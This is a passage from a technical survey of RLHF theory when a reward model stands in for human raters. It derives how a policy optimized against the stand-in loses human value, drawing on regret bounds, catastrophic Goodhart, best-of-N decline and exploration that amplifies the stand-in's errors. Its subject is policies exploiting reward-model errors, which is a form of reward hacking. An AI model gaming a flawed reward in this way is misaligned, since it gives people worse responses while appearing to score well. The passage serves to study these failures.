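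Newer work has refined other parts of the bounds. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026), Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes dropped the KL penalty and studied general reward functions. If rewards range from −5 to 5, the flatness of the logistic curve can put a factor of over 22,000 into a regret bound. They confined this factor to a term that matters less as T grows, and concluded that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as learning from direct ratings. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues gave a bound that depends on how well the comparisons collected so far cover the space of responses. They measured regret as the gap between the best policy's win rate and the learner's.

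### Whose reward the bounds concern

All these results assume that the same reward generates the labels and is used to judge the policies. Ben Yahmed and colleagues call this reward f*, and most of the others call it r* or R*. The proofs don't require it to be a person's reward. Xiong and colleagues describe the source of ground-truth rewards as "human, or a very large model", and in their experiments they use UltraRM-13B, a public reward model. Their theorem applies to either labeller separately but implies nothing about how the two differ.

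With a stand-in, r* is therefore r_L, and the theorem limits stand-in regret if the stand-in meets the other assumptions. A scalar reward model with randomly drawn labels meets the assumption about labels, but a stand-in that always picks the more likely answer does not. Its choices fit the general preference model of Wu and colleagues, which allows probabilities of 0 and 1, but the guarantee then concerns how often the stand-in picks a policy's responses rather than the size of the policy's rewards.

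The theorems also require the true reward to be among the candidates that the learner can fit. This can fail even in a simulation, if the simulator is too complex for the fitted reward model to reproduce, as in the experiments of Asghari and colleagues. Some misfit would then remain however many labels the learner collects, so the theorems would not guarantee that even stand-in regret per round goes to zero. Most of the theorems also assume that the algorithm can compute the optimal policy for the fitted reward exactly, whereas PPO and DPO only approximate it.

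If all these conditions hold, the learner has small stand-in regret, and its human regret then depends on the difference between the two rewards.

### From stand-in regret to human regret

Let e(x, a) = r_H(x, a) − r_L(x, a). This is positive when people value a response more than the stand-in does, and negative when the stand-in overrates it. Write ē(π) for the average of e over the prompts and the responses that π gives to them. Let J_H and J_L be the objective with each reward, and π_H and π_L the policies that maximize them. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward, so for any policy

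J_H(π) = J_L(π) + ē(π).

Applying this to π_H and to the learner's policy π_t gives the human loss in round t:

J_H(π_H) − J_H(π_t) = [J_L(π_H) − J_L(π_t)] + [ē(π_H) − ē(π_t)].

The policy π_L has the highest possible J_L, so J_L(π_H) can't exceed J_L(π_L). Replacing the one by the other turns the first bracket into the stand-in loss for the round and can only make the right-hand side larger. Adding up the rounds gives

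Human regret(T) ≤ Stand-in regret(T) + the sum over rounds of [ē(π_H) − ē(π_t)].

The published theorems control the first term on the right. The second term compares the stand-in's errors on the learner's current responses with its errors on the responses that the best policy for people would give. Any error that is the same for all responses to a prompt cancels out. The term is positive when the stand-in overrates the learner's responses relative to the best policy's.

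More labels from the stand-in don't shrink the second term. Suppose e is zero on the responses of π_H but averages −0.1 on the responses the learner settles on. The second term then grows by 0.1 per round, to 100,000 after a million rounds. A stand-in regret of 10 · log(T) would be only about 138 by then. Exploration can change the second term, because it changes which responses the learner gives and which pairs the stand-in labels.

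The inequality can overstate human regret because replacing π_H with π_L loosened the bound. The exact long-run loss follows from the formula for the optimal policy.

### The loss that remains after learning

The formula for the best policy under the human reward is π_H = π_0 · exp(r_H/η) / Z_H. Solving it for the reward gives

r_H(x, a) = η log(π_H(a | x) / π_0(a | x)) + η log Z_H(x).

Put this into J_H(π). The average reward now contains the term −η log π_0 and the KL penalty contains +η log π_0, so π_0 cancels. The result is the average of η log Z_H over prompts, minus η · KL(π, π_H). That KL is zero when π is π_H itself, so for every policy

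J_H(π_H) − J_H(π) = η · KL(π, π_H).

The same identity holds with r_L and π_L, and it also follows from two lemmas in the paper by Xiong and colleagues. A policy's loss is therefore η times its KL divergence from the best policy, whichever reward defines "best". If the learner's average stand-in regret goes to zero, its policies approach π_L on average. Once it reaches π_L, stand-in regret stops growing, and human regret grows in every round by exactly

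η · KL(π_L, π_H).

This is zero only if the two optimal policies are the same, which requires e to be constant across the possible responses to each prompt.

The size of this loss depends on how much e varies. Suppose that, for each prompt, the errors across responses lie within a range of width 2ε. Then the transfer inequality limits the loss to 2ε per round, because π_L has zero stand-in regret and two averages of e can't differ by more than the width of its range.

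A second limit is tighter when ε is small. The logarithm of π_H/π_L equals e/η plus a constant for each prompt. Expanding the KL divergence to second order, with the exact remainder, shows that it equals half the variance of e/η under some policy between π_L and π_H. A quantity confined to a range of width 2ε has a variance of at most ε², so the KL is at most ε²/(2η²). Multiplying by η gives

Human regret per round at π_L ≤ the smaller of 2ε and ε²/(2η).

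Zhao and colleagues use a similar variance formula for estimation error, and the squared errors behind the logarithmic bounds come from it. Estimation error shrinks as labels accumulate, so its squares add up slowly, but the stand-in's bias stays the same, so its square adds the same amount of regret in every round.

With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.005 per round at η = 1 and 0.05 at η = 0.1. It reaches 2ε = 0.2 at η = 0.025 and stays there for smaller η.

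These limits apply to a learner that has reached π_L, but average human regret is close to its final value once average stand-in regret is small. If R is the stand-in regret after T rounds, average human regret differs from η · KL(π_L, π_H) by at most R/T + ε · √(2R/(ηT)). The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much an average can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence. With R = 50 after 100,000 rounds, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the difference is at most about 0.02.

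Weaker regularization raises the limit because it turns the same error in reward into a larger error in probability. If the stand-in overrates one response by 0.5 and is right about another, the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's is e^(0.5/η) times as large under π_L as under π_H. That factor is 1.6 at η = 1 and 148 at η = 0.1.

But the actual loss doesn't always rise as η falls. Suppose π_0 gives two responses equal probability, people's rewards for them are 1 and 0, and the stand-in's are 0.5 and 0. The stand-in ranks the responses correctly but underestimates the gap between them. The loss is 0.028 at η = 1 and 0.032 at η = 0.25, but only 0.003 at η = 0.1, because the optimal policies for both rewards then choose the first response almost every time. The loss persists under strong optimization when the stand-in's highest-scoring response is one that people like less.

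### An example with three responses

Consider one prompt with three possible responses. The third could be a rare, polished answer with a serious mistake that the stand-in misses.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under π_0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Human reward r_H | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Stand-in reward r_L | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The stand-in scores the first two responses correctly and overrates the third by 3. Only about 2% of pairs drawn from π_0 include the third response, so the stand-in's average error over all pairs drawn from π_0 would be small.

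At η = 1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the three probabilities by e^1, e^0 and e^2, which gives 1.359, 0.490 and 0.074. Dividing by their sum, 1.923, gives π_L = (0.707, 0.255, 0.038). The same calculation with the human rewards gives π_H = (0.734, 0.264, 0.002). The stand-in's error raises the probability of the third response from 0.2% to about 4%. The KL divergence of π_L from π_H is 0.078, so human regret grows by about 0.08 per round.

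At η = 0.25, each reward is multiplied by 4 before exponentiation. The third response gets a factor of e^8, about 2,981, while the first gets e^4, about 55. This more than offsets the third response starting out 50 times less likely. The stand-in's optimal policy is (0.474, 0.009, 0.518), whereas the best policy for people would give the first response 98% of the time. Human regret is about 1.37 per round, of which about 1.03 is lost human reward and 0.34 is the extra KL penalty for moving so far from π_0 toward a bad response.

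The next table shows the results for four values of η. Its last column gives the human regret of the untrained reference policy.

| η | Share of third response under π_L | Human regret per round at π_L | Human regret per round at π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 52% | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 2.38 | 0.44 |

People are better off with the trained policy than with the reference policy at η = 1, but worse off at η = 0.5 and below. Stand-in regret is zero at π_L in every row, so measuring it would not reveal this difference. After 1,000 rounds at π_L, human regret would be about 78 at η = 1 and about 1,370 at η = 0.25.

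The actual losses here are well below the general limits. The errors are 0, 0 and −3, so ε is 1.5, and the limit is 1.125 at η = 1 and 3 at η = 0.25. The loss at η = 1 is much smaller than its limit because the overrated response is still rare.

### Why a better algorithm can't avoid the loss

A learner whose labels all come from the stand-in has no evidence about which errors the stand-in makes, however well it explores.

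Imagine two populations of people, A and B, with rewards

r_A = r_L + e and r_B = r_L − e.

The stand-in differs from the two populations by equal amounts in opposite directions. Its labels depend only on r_L, so they have the same distribution whichever population the learner is meant to serve. An algorithm that receives only these labels therefore produces the same policies with the same probabilities in both cases, no matter how many labels it collects or how it chooses the pairs.

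Let π_A and π_B be the best policies for the two populations. Under the identity above, a policy π loses η · KL(π, π_A) with population A and η · KL(π, π_B) with population B. Averaging the two losses combines their logarithms into the logarithm of √(π_A · π_B). The errors +e and −e cancel in this product, which leaves a multiple of π_0 · exp(r_L/η), and hence of π_L. For one prompt, the average loss is therefore

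η · KL(π, π_L) − η log S, where S is the sum over responses of √(π_A · π_B).

With several prompts, both terms are averaged over the prompts. Only the first term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π_L. The stand-in's optimal policy therefore has the lowest possible average loss, which is −η log S. S equals 1 if π_A and π_B are the same and is smaller otherwise, so this loss is positive whenever the two populations want different policies. Since the average can't exceed the larger of the two losses, every algorithm loses at least −η log S per round, in expectation, with at least one population.

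The people in the three-response example above are population A. Population B has rewards of 1, 0 and 5, so it values the third response even more than the stand-in does. At η = 1, the policy π_L loses 0.08 per round with A and 0.43 with B, an average of 0.26. At η = 0.25, it loses 1.37 with A and 1.28 with B, an average of 1.33. A policy that avoided the third response would do better for A but would have a higher average loss over the two populations.

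A designer may have good reason to think one population is more realistic than the other. For example, past experience may suggest that the stand-in tends to overrate polished answers. A more cautious policy than π_L could then do better on average, but the reason for caution comes from outside the stand-in's labels.

Human labels also break the symmetry if they compare the right pair of responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people in population A would prefer the first response to the third 88% of the time, and people in population B only 2% of the time, so a few human comparisons of those two responses would usually be enough to tell the populations apart. Comparing the first and second responses would not help, because A and B agree about those.

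### What the guarantee certifies

A regret guarantee for a learning algorithm holds for any labeller that meets its assumptions. If people's choices followed a single Bradley-Terry reward that the learner could fit, the same theorem would limit regret measured by that reward. Real raters meet these assumptions only approximately, so how well the guarantee holds for human labels depends on how close the approximation is.

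Simulated labels are useful for checking whether an algorithm learns efficiently. An experimenter who uses a reward model as the labeller can look up r_L for any response, which is impossible for r_H. If the learner's policies keep scoring badly under r_L, the fault lies in the exploration, the fitting or the policy training, not in any difference between the stand-in and people. VPO fails in this way in Li and Yan's example. It gets stuck because of the comparisons it chooses, and it would get stuck in the same way if people with those rewards supplied the labels.

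## Which errors in a stand-in matter

A policy π_L that has fully learned the stand-in's preferences loses η · KL(π_L, π_H) of human value in every round. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also proves this identity for KL-regularized training in general. Nobody can compute the loss in practice, because π_H depends on the unobserved human reward, so developers have to judge a stand-in by some summary of its error e = r_H − r_L. They could use the largest error on any response, the average error on a comparison dataset, the average error on the trained policy's responses, or the share of pairs the stand-in ranks correctly. In the examples below, "loss" means human regret per round at π_L.

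### Worst-case error

The earlier limit on the loss, the smaller of 2ε and ε²/(2η), holds for any reference policy and any source of data, as long as the errors for each prompt lie within a range of width 2ε.

The measure's weakness is that it treats overrating and underrating alike. In the earlier example with three responses, people give the third a reward of −1 and π_0 produces it 1% of the time. Suppose the stand-in scores the first two correctly and the third −11. Then ε is 5, and at η = 1 the limit on the loss is 10. The actual loss is only 0.002, because the best policy for people almost never gives the third response. If the stand-in scores the third response 9 instead, ε is still 5, but π_L gives that response 98% of the time and the loss is 6.0.

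Worst-case error is also impossible to measure for real text. An audit covers a finite number of responses, and the largest error may be on one that nobody checked.

### Average error and rare responses

Developers usually estimate the average error on held-out comparisons, which resemble the stand-in's training data. This average can be small even when the error on a rare response is large, as in the three-response example.

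In one example, a prompt has a good response, which people give a reward of 1, and a bad response, which they give 0. The reference policy π_0 gives the bad response one time in a million. The stand-in scores the good response correctly but gives the bad one 3.8, so its average absolute error on responses from π_0 is about 0.000004. At η = 0.1, the extra 2.8 of reward multiplies the odds of the bad response by e^28, or about 1.4 trillion, so the trained policy gives the bad response almost every time. Its loss is about 2.4 (1 from lost human reward and 1.4 from the KL penalty), compared with almost zero for the untrained policy.

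Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) studied this mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* and concluded that low training error does not guarantee low regret. The two-response example shows why no fixed level of average error is safe. Let p be the probability of the bad response under π_0. The overrating needed to make that response dominate grows only like η · log(1/p), while the response's weight in the average error is p. As the response becomes rarer under π_0, the average error can therefore approach zero while the loss stays large.

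Whether a small average error guarantees a small loss depends on whether the data distribution or the average error is fixed first. If the distribution is fixed first and gives every response a probability of at least p, no single error can exceed the average error divided by p, so a small enough average guarantees a small worst-case error and hence a small loss. But if the average error is fixed first, some distribution makes a bad response so rare that even a large error on it fits within that average. Language is close to the second case, because a 100-token answer has a probability of about 10^−30 if each token has a probability of one half.

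Regularization helps, but less than one might hope. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives only the highest-scoring response, so one overrated response can ruin it, however rare that response was. With the penalty, neither π_L nor π_H can give a response more than e^(R/η) times its probability under π_0, where R is the width of the range of rewards. If the data come from π_0, the transfer inequality then gives

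Loss ≤ 2 · e^(R/η) · average absolute error.

For R = 1, the multiplier is about 5 at η = 1 and about 44,000 at η = 0.1. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 at η = 0.1 would require an average error of about two parts in a million. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this effect as a prediction problem under the reference policy, with weights that grow exponentially with reward. A test set that weights all examples equally doesn't measure that weighted error.

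Some theoretical work uses a measure of error between the average and the maximum. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) assumes a bound on a "tilted" average of the squared error, which gives large errors more weight as the tilt increases.

### Error under the trained policy

Developers can avoid the distribution mismatch by checking the stand-in on the trained policy's own responses. This check finds responses that the stand-in overrates, because training makes them common, but it misses good responses that the stand-in underrates, because training makes them rare.

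Suppose π_0 gives an ordinary response 90% of the time and an excellent one 10% of the time. People give the ordinary response a reward of 0 and the excellent one a reward of 1, but the stand-in gives them 0 and −1. At η = 0.1, the trained policy gives the excellent response about five times in a million. The stand-in's average error on the policy's responses is only 0.00001, so raters who audited those responses would find its scores almost perfectly accurate. Yet the loss is 0.78, because the best policy under people's rewards would give the excellent response almost every time.

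The transfer inequality therefore depends on the stand-in's error under both π_L and π_H. Nobody has samples from π_H, so an audit must include responses that the trained policy no longer gives.

### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the stand-in ranks the response that people prefer higher. Benchmarks report it because computing it requires only preference labels, not human rewards. If the stand-in ranks every pair correctly, the loss disappears as η approaches zero, as in the earlier example with two responses.

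At a positive η, perfect accuracy guarantees much less. Suppose π_0 gives two responses equal probability, people's rewards are 1 and 0, and the stand-in's are 0.01 and 0. At η = 0.1, the trained policy gives the better response 52.5% of the time, while the best policy gives it more than 99.99% of the time. Training reduces the loss only from 0.43 to 0.41. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports a similar experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which shrank the differences between responses' ground-truth rewards without changing their order. Training on this perfectly accurate reward worked less well than training on less accurate ones, because the compressed scores varied too little to guide the policy.

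Training on a highly accurate stand-in can also cause harm. In the original three-response example, the stand-in overrates the third response by 3 but correctly ranks 96% of the pairs of different responses drawn from π_0. Training on it at η = 0.25 still leaves people much worse off than before.

How well accuracy predicts results depends on which reward models one compares. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B on data with different shares of flipped labels. Each model in turn served as the gold reward model for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the achievable gold reward gained by optimizing against the non-gold model. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring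 one, and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different results.

Testing a reward model on responses from the model being optimized did not consistently make its accuracy a better predictor of the policy's performance after optimization. The choice of which responses to compare mattered more. For PPO, the best predictor was accuracy on pairs of one high-ranking and one middling response. This fits the theory, since strong optimization moves the policy toward the top of the ranking, where errors have the most influence.

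### Heavy-tailed errors

Many small probabilities of overrating can together cause the same failure as one overrated response. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the distribution of scores over all the reference policy's responses. They write the stand-in's reward as the human reward plus an error, and ask how fast the probability of very high values falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

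Their first theorem states that if the scores under π_0 are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence from π_0 as small as one likes. The proof constructs the policy directly:

1. Choose a target gain c and a high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, and keep their relative probabilities unchanged.
3. These responses score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average score.
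4. The KL cost is at most about (c/t) · log((c/t)/F(t)), where F(t) is the probability of exceeding t under π_0.

For a heavy tail, −log F(t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence needed for a given gain approaches zero as t rises. Suppose F(t) = t^(−3) and the gain is c = 10. At t = 10,000, the policy gives extreme responses one time in a thousand and the KL divergence is about 0.02. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.0003. For the light tail F(t) = e^(−t), the KL divergence needed for the same gain approaches 10.

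If human reward is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is near zero also has nearly the same average human reward as the reference policy. The heavy tail must then lie in the error, and the policy's enormous stand-in reward brings people no benefit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Changing η does not fix the problem, because with a heavy-tailed score the average of exp(r_L/η) is infinite for every η. The formula for the optimal policy then no longer defines a policy, and J_L has no maximum.

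If the stand-in's error is light-tailed and independent of human reward, the optimal policy's human reward rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided that human reward has no upper limit. A very high score is then good evidence of high human reward, because error alone is unlikely to produce it.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give an example of what can happen without it. Human reward has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when human reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of human reward. Yet extreme scores come almost entirely from middling responses, since only those have any error. Kwa and colleagues say that average human reward approaches 0 as scores rise. It actually approaches 1, because responses near the top of the noisy range need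 the least error to reach a high score, but it still doesn't grow without limit.

Their theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies with high stand-in reward exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. They think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which may still raise human reward. Most of the regret theorems assume a bounded reward, which also rules out heavy tails. The multiplier e^(R/η) remains, however, so the loss can still be large when η is small.

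### Tails in practice

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B and a model built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

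Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that the Starling reward model would score highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. The scores combine human reward and error, so light-tailed scores suggest that the error is light-tailed but don't prove it. Earlier experiments had nevertheless found overoptimization in small reward models. Kwa and colleagues attribute that overoptimization to errors that depend on human reward.

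*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether excessive optimization is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and adds a benign case, in which the measure stops being informative at high values but the goal still reaches its maximum.

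*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences for best-of-N sampling when human reward is bounded. In the first three rows of the table, the error is independent of human reward.

| Error in the score | Average human reward at extremely high scores | Effect of increasing N |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The highest possible | Keeps improving |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Between the average and the highest | Improves, then levels off |
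| Student's t (heavy tails) | The average over all responses | Returns to random selection |
| Normal, with a spread that depends on human reward | The level at which the spread is widest | Can end below random selection |

The last row matters most for language models, since a reward model may well be less reliable on bad or unusual responses. In one simulated case with this failure, the scores still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for when the decline begins, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers are each normally distributed. If right answers score higher on average by m, and the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is larger by s, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at about N = exp(m²/(2s²)) samples. With m = 1, that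 is about 7 samples for s = 0.5 and about 3,000 for s = 0.25.

A small test can miss an error that affects only the top-scoring responses. Gui and colleagues prove that if two stand-ins differ only in how good the responses in their top-scoring fraction δ are, their best-of-N results differ by at most N·δ times the range of human reward. An error confined to the top 0.1% of responses therefore changes the result by at most 1% of that range at N = 10, but can dominate the result at N = 1,000.

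Learned reward models showed few failures on real data. They were tested on sets of 32 responses per prompt in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code, with correctness as the human reward. All the confirmed failures were in code generation. In a separate test, a reward model saw answers to mathematics problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by six percentage points at N = 256. Most of these tasks have checkable answers, so the results are weak evidence about matters of taste.

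The shape of the tail can also differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates it for each prompt from the highest scores among the sampled responses. This requires no human labels, but scores alone aren't enough to tell whether a high score reflects quality or error.

### Errors that stall or speed up training

The measures so far concern a policy that has finished learning, and real training may stop long before that. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze the path that training takes under policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. In their simplest model, each response has a logit, a number that determines its probability. The logit changes at a rate equal to

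current probability × (reward − the policy's current average reward).

A response gains probability quickly only if it is already fairly common and better than average. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. The policy starts by giving the best response 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, so its average reward is about −0.82. The mediocre response's logit then rises 89 times as fast as the best one's, and the mediocre response takes probability from all the others, including the best. Once the policy gives the mediocre response nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the updates almost vanish.

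Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. If the stand-in wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, that response no longer gains probability, and the policy moves straight to the best response. Training is then faster than it would have been with the correct reward.

They use this analysis to sort errors by their effect on training:

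- **Harmful:** a high score for a bad response, or a middling score for a bad response that starts out more common than the best one. In the second case, the best response still has the highest score, but the policy can stall on the bad one.
- **Harmless:** a wrong score that is still below the policy's initial average, or a wrong score for a response that the initial policy almost never gives.
- **Helpful:** a low score for a mediocre response that would otherwise delay training.

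The claim about rare responses is consistent with the one-in-a-million example because the two concern different amounts of optimization. The theorem covers a fixed training time, and the initial probability below which it applies shrinks exponentially as that time grows. A rare overrated response may have no effect in a short run and still dominate the optimal policy. The theory also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, a simple linear policy and no KL penalty.

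An experiment with checkable instructions supports the mechanism. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on prompts that each imposed two constraints. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for meeting either one could leave the model meeting only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it met both could teach it to meet both, though partial credit worked better in some other cases. Rubric rewards, which typically add up credit for separate criteria, carry the same risk.

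The analysis implies that ordinary accuracy counts the wrong mistakes when used to choose a stand-in. Shang and colleagues define a harm-aware accuracy that does not count a misranking as an error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models against 13 public reward models and used another reward model as the truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

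These correlations are much lower than those Wen and colleagues found. A likely reason is that they compared versions of one model that differed only in their share of flipped labels, whereas the 13 public models differ in architecture, training data and the scale of their scores. Accuracy may indicate fairly well how noisy a reward model's training labels were but still be a poor guide to which of two unrelated reward models will train the better policy.

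### Bounds for faulty feedback

Bandit theory, the study of learning from the results of one's own choices, can also describe the stand-in's error as corrupted labels or as a reward that the learner's model can't represent. The bounds below omit constants and most logarithms.

| Result | Feedback | Fault | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di and colleagues | Comparisons | C flipped labels | dC/κ |
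| Lattimore and colleagues | Ratings | Reward within ε of a linear function | ε · √d · T |
| Hong and colleagues | Ratings, with a KL penalty | Reward within ζ of a candidate function | ζ² · T/η |

In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) assume a linear human reward, as Xiong and colleagues do, with d features and weights of total size at most B. An adversary sees each pair and the true label, and may flip up to C labels in all. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it is very uncertain, which limits how far one flipped label can move the estimate. Its regret over T rounds, counted for both responses and without a KL penalty, is about d√T/κ + dC/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. They prove that no algorithm can do better in general,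 except by logarithmic factors.

A biased stand-in fits this model. If people prefer the first response with probability p and the stand-in with probability q, one can reproduce the stand-in's labels by flipping a share |p − q| of the human labels. In the earlier example, with 60% and 45%, the share is 15%. C is then about T times the average of |p − q| over the pairs the learner chooses, so the extra regret grows in proportion to T.

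The bound becomes uninformative even at low error rates. With B = 1, regret can't exceed 4 per round, and κ is about 0.105 for the logistic curve. With d = 10, the extra term passes 4 per round once the stand-in flips about 4% of labels. The algorithm also needs a tolerance for C set in advance, and if the true C is higher, the guarantee allows regret proportional to T. Di and colleagues show that a tolerance of about √T adds almost no regret when no labels are wrong. For a million comparisons, that covers about 1,000 flipped labels, or 0.1%. The theory allows for an adversary that picks the most damaging labels to flip, so a stand-in's actual regret can be far smaller than the bound.

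Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, assume k possible actions, noisy ratings of single actions, and rewards that lie within ε of a linear function of d features on every action. Their algorithm's regret is at most a constant times

√(d · T · log(kT)) + ε · T · √d · log T.

The first term describes ordinary learning, and the second grows in proportion to T because the misfit never goes away. They also show that the factor √d is hard to avoid, because finding an action within about ε of the best can require trying nearly every action. This factor doesn't appear in ordinary prediction, where test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. It appears here because a bandit learner looks for the action with the highest estimated reward, which may be one where the estimate is unusually wrong.

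This theorem assumes that ratings come from the true reward, so it applies most directly to a learner whose reward model is too simple to reproduce the stand-in. For that learner, even stand-in regret keeps growing. A related result in the same paper assumes that human reward is exactly linear and that each of the stand-in's ratings is off by at most β. A linear model fitted to the ratings of well-chosen responses can then be off by up to β · √(2d) on other responses. With d = 50, a bias of 0.02 could become an error of 0.2. A learner that could reproduce the stand-in exactly would keep the bias at 0.02, so a simpler reward model can magnify the stand-in's errors as well as smooth them.

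Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, extend the logarithmic bound of Zhao and colleagues to rewards outside the learner's set of candidates. If some candidate comes within ζ of the true reward on every response, then, up to a constant,

Regret(T) ≤ (1/η) · [D · log(N·T/δ) + T · ζ²].

The extra regret per round has the same form as the limit ε²/(2η) on the loss from stand-in bias, and for the same reason. The theorem requires ratings rather than comparisons. It also requires the algorithm to know ζ in advance, though Hong and colleagues note that a standard method can search over possible values. They leave two cases to future work: heavy-tailed errors, and errors measured only on the policy's own responses.

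## How exploration finds and spreads the stand-in's errors

An online learner selects which responses to compare, which affects which of the stand-in's errors enter its data. Exploration favors responses whose scores are uncertain but could be high. Human labels on these comparisons correct the learner's mistakes. But if the stand-in makes the same mistake as the learner, its labels reinforce that mistake, and the learner draws its next comparisons from similar responses.

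### The same mistake under two labellers

In the earlier three-response example, π_0 produces the third response 1% of the time, people give it a reward of −1, and the stand-in gives it 2. Suppose the learner already has correct scores for the first two responses but no labels on the third. Because the third response looks like other good answers, the learner gives it a score of 1, which is 2 higher than the human reward.

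Suppose η is 0.25 and each round collects 1,000 pairs, with both responses drawn from the current policy. The table shows one update of the learner with each labeller, assuming that the refitted scores match the labeller's.

| Step | People label | The stand-in labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the third response under the first policy | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Pairs of the first and third responses | About 37 | About 37 |
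| Result of those comparisons | The first response wins about 33 | The third response wins about 27 |
| New score of the third response | −1 | 2 |
| Share of the third response under the next policy | Less than 0.001% | 52% |
| Next round's pairs of the third response with another | Almost none | About 500 |

The learner needs 37 comparisons to find its mistake when humans label them, and the bad response then disappears. If the stand-in labels the same 37 comparisons, they make the mistake worse, and the next round adds about 500 more that support it. The learner's estimation error still falls, as guaranteed in theory, but only because the learner is estimating the stand-in's wrong score more precisely.

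The process doesn't run away. The fitted score settles at 2, and the policy settles at the stand-in's optimum, π_L.

### Why early agreement says little about the end of training

People and the stand-in disagree about exactly the pairs that include the third response. They agree on 96% of the pairs of different responses drawn from π_0, 47% of those drawn from the learner's first policy in the table, and only 1.6% of those drawn from π_L. Agreement falls because the mix of pairs changes, while people's preferences and the stand-in's scores stay the same.

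The fall is steeper when optimization is stronger:

| Source of the pairs | Agreement between people and the stand-in |
|---|---|
| π_0 | 96% |
| π_L at η = 1 | 83% |
| π_L at η = 0.5 | 44% |
| π_L at η = 0.25 | 1.6% |
| π_L at η = 0.1 | About one pair in ten million |

The formula for the optimal policy explains the pattern. Up to a constant, the probability of drawing responses a and b from π_L is their probability under π_0 times

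exp((r_L(x, a) + r_L(x, b)) / η).

The stand-in's rewards add up to 1 for the first and second responses, and to 3 for the first and third. At η = 0.25, this difference multiplies the odds of getting the first and third responses rather than the first and second by about 2,981. This far outweighs the effect of π_0, under which the first and second are 49 times as common.

If a developer measures the stand-in's agreement with human raters before training, the result is an average over response pairs that training may make rare. The pairs that replace them have high stand-in rewards, and responses that the stand-in overrates are among those with the highest rewards. Agreement of 96% before training therefore does not guarantee any minimum level of agreement at the end.

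In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study attempts to remove a single bias from a reward model, such as a preference for length. A correction can succeed, push the policy toward a different bias, or go too far and lower the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that all three outcomes can produce identical results on a fixed audit set, whatever score the developer computes from it, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the set. Developers can tell the outcomes apart by checking several features of the trained policies' own responses.

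### Errors that cancel until the learner selects pairs

Du and colleagues express the effect of pair selection in one equation. They assume that human reward is a weighted sum of known features, and use these symbols:

- Z is a comparison, made up of a prompt and two responses in a fixed order.
- X(Z) is the features of the first response minus those of the second.
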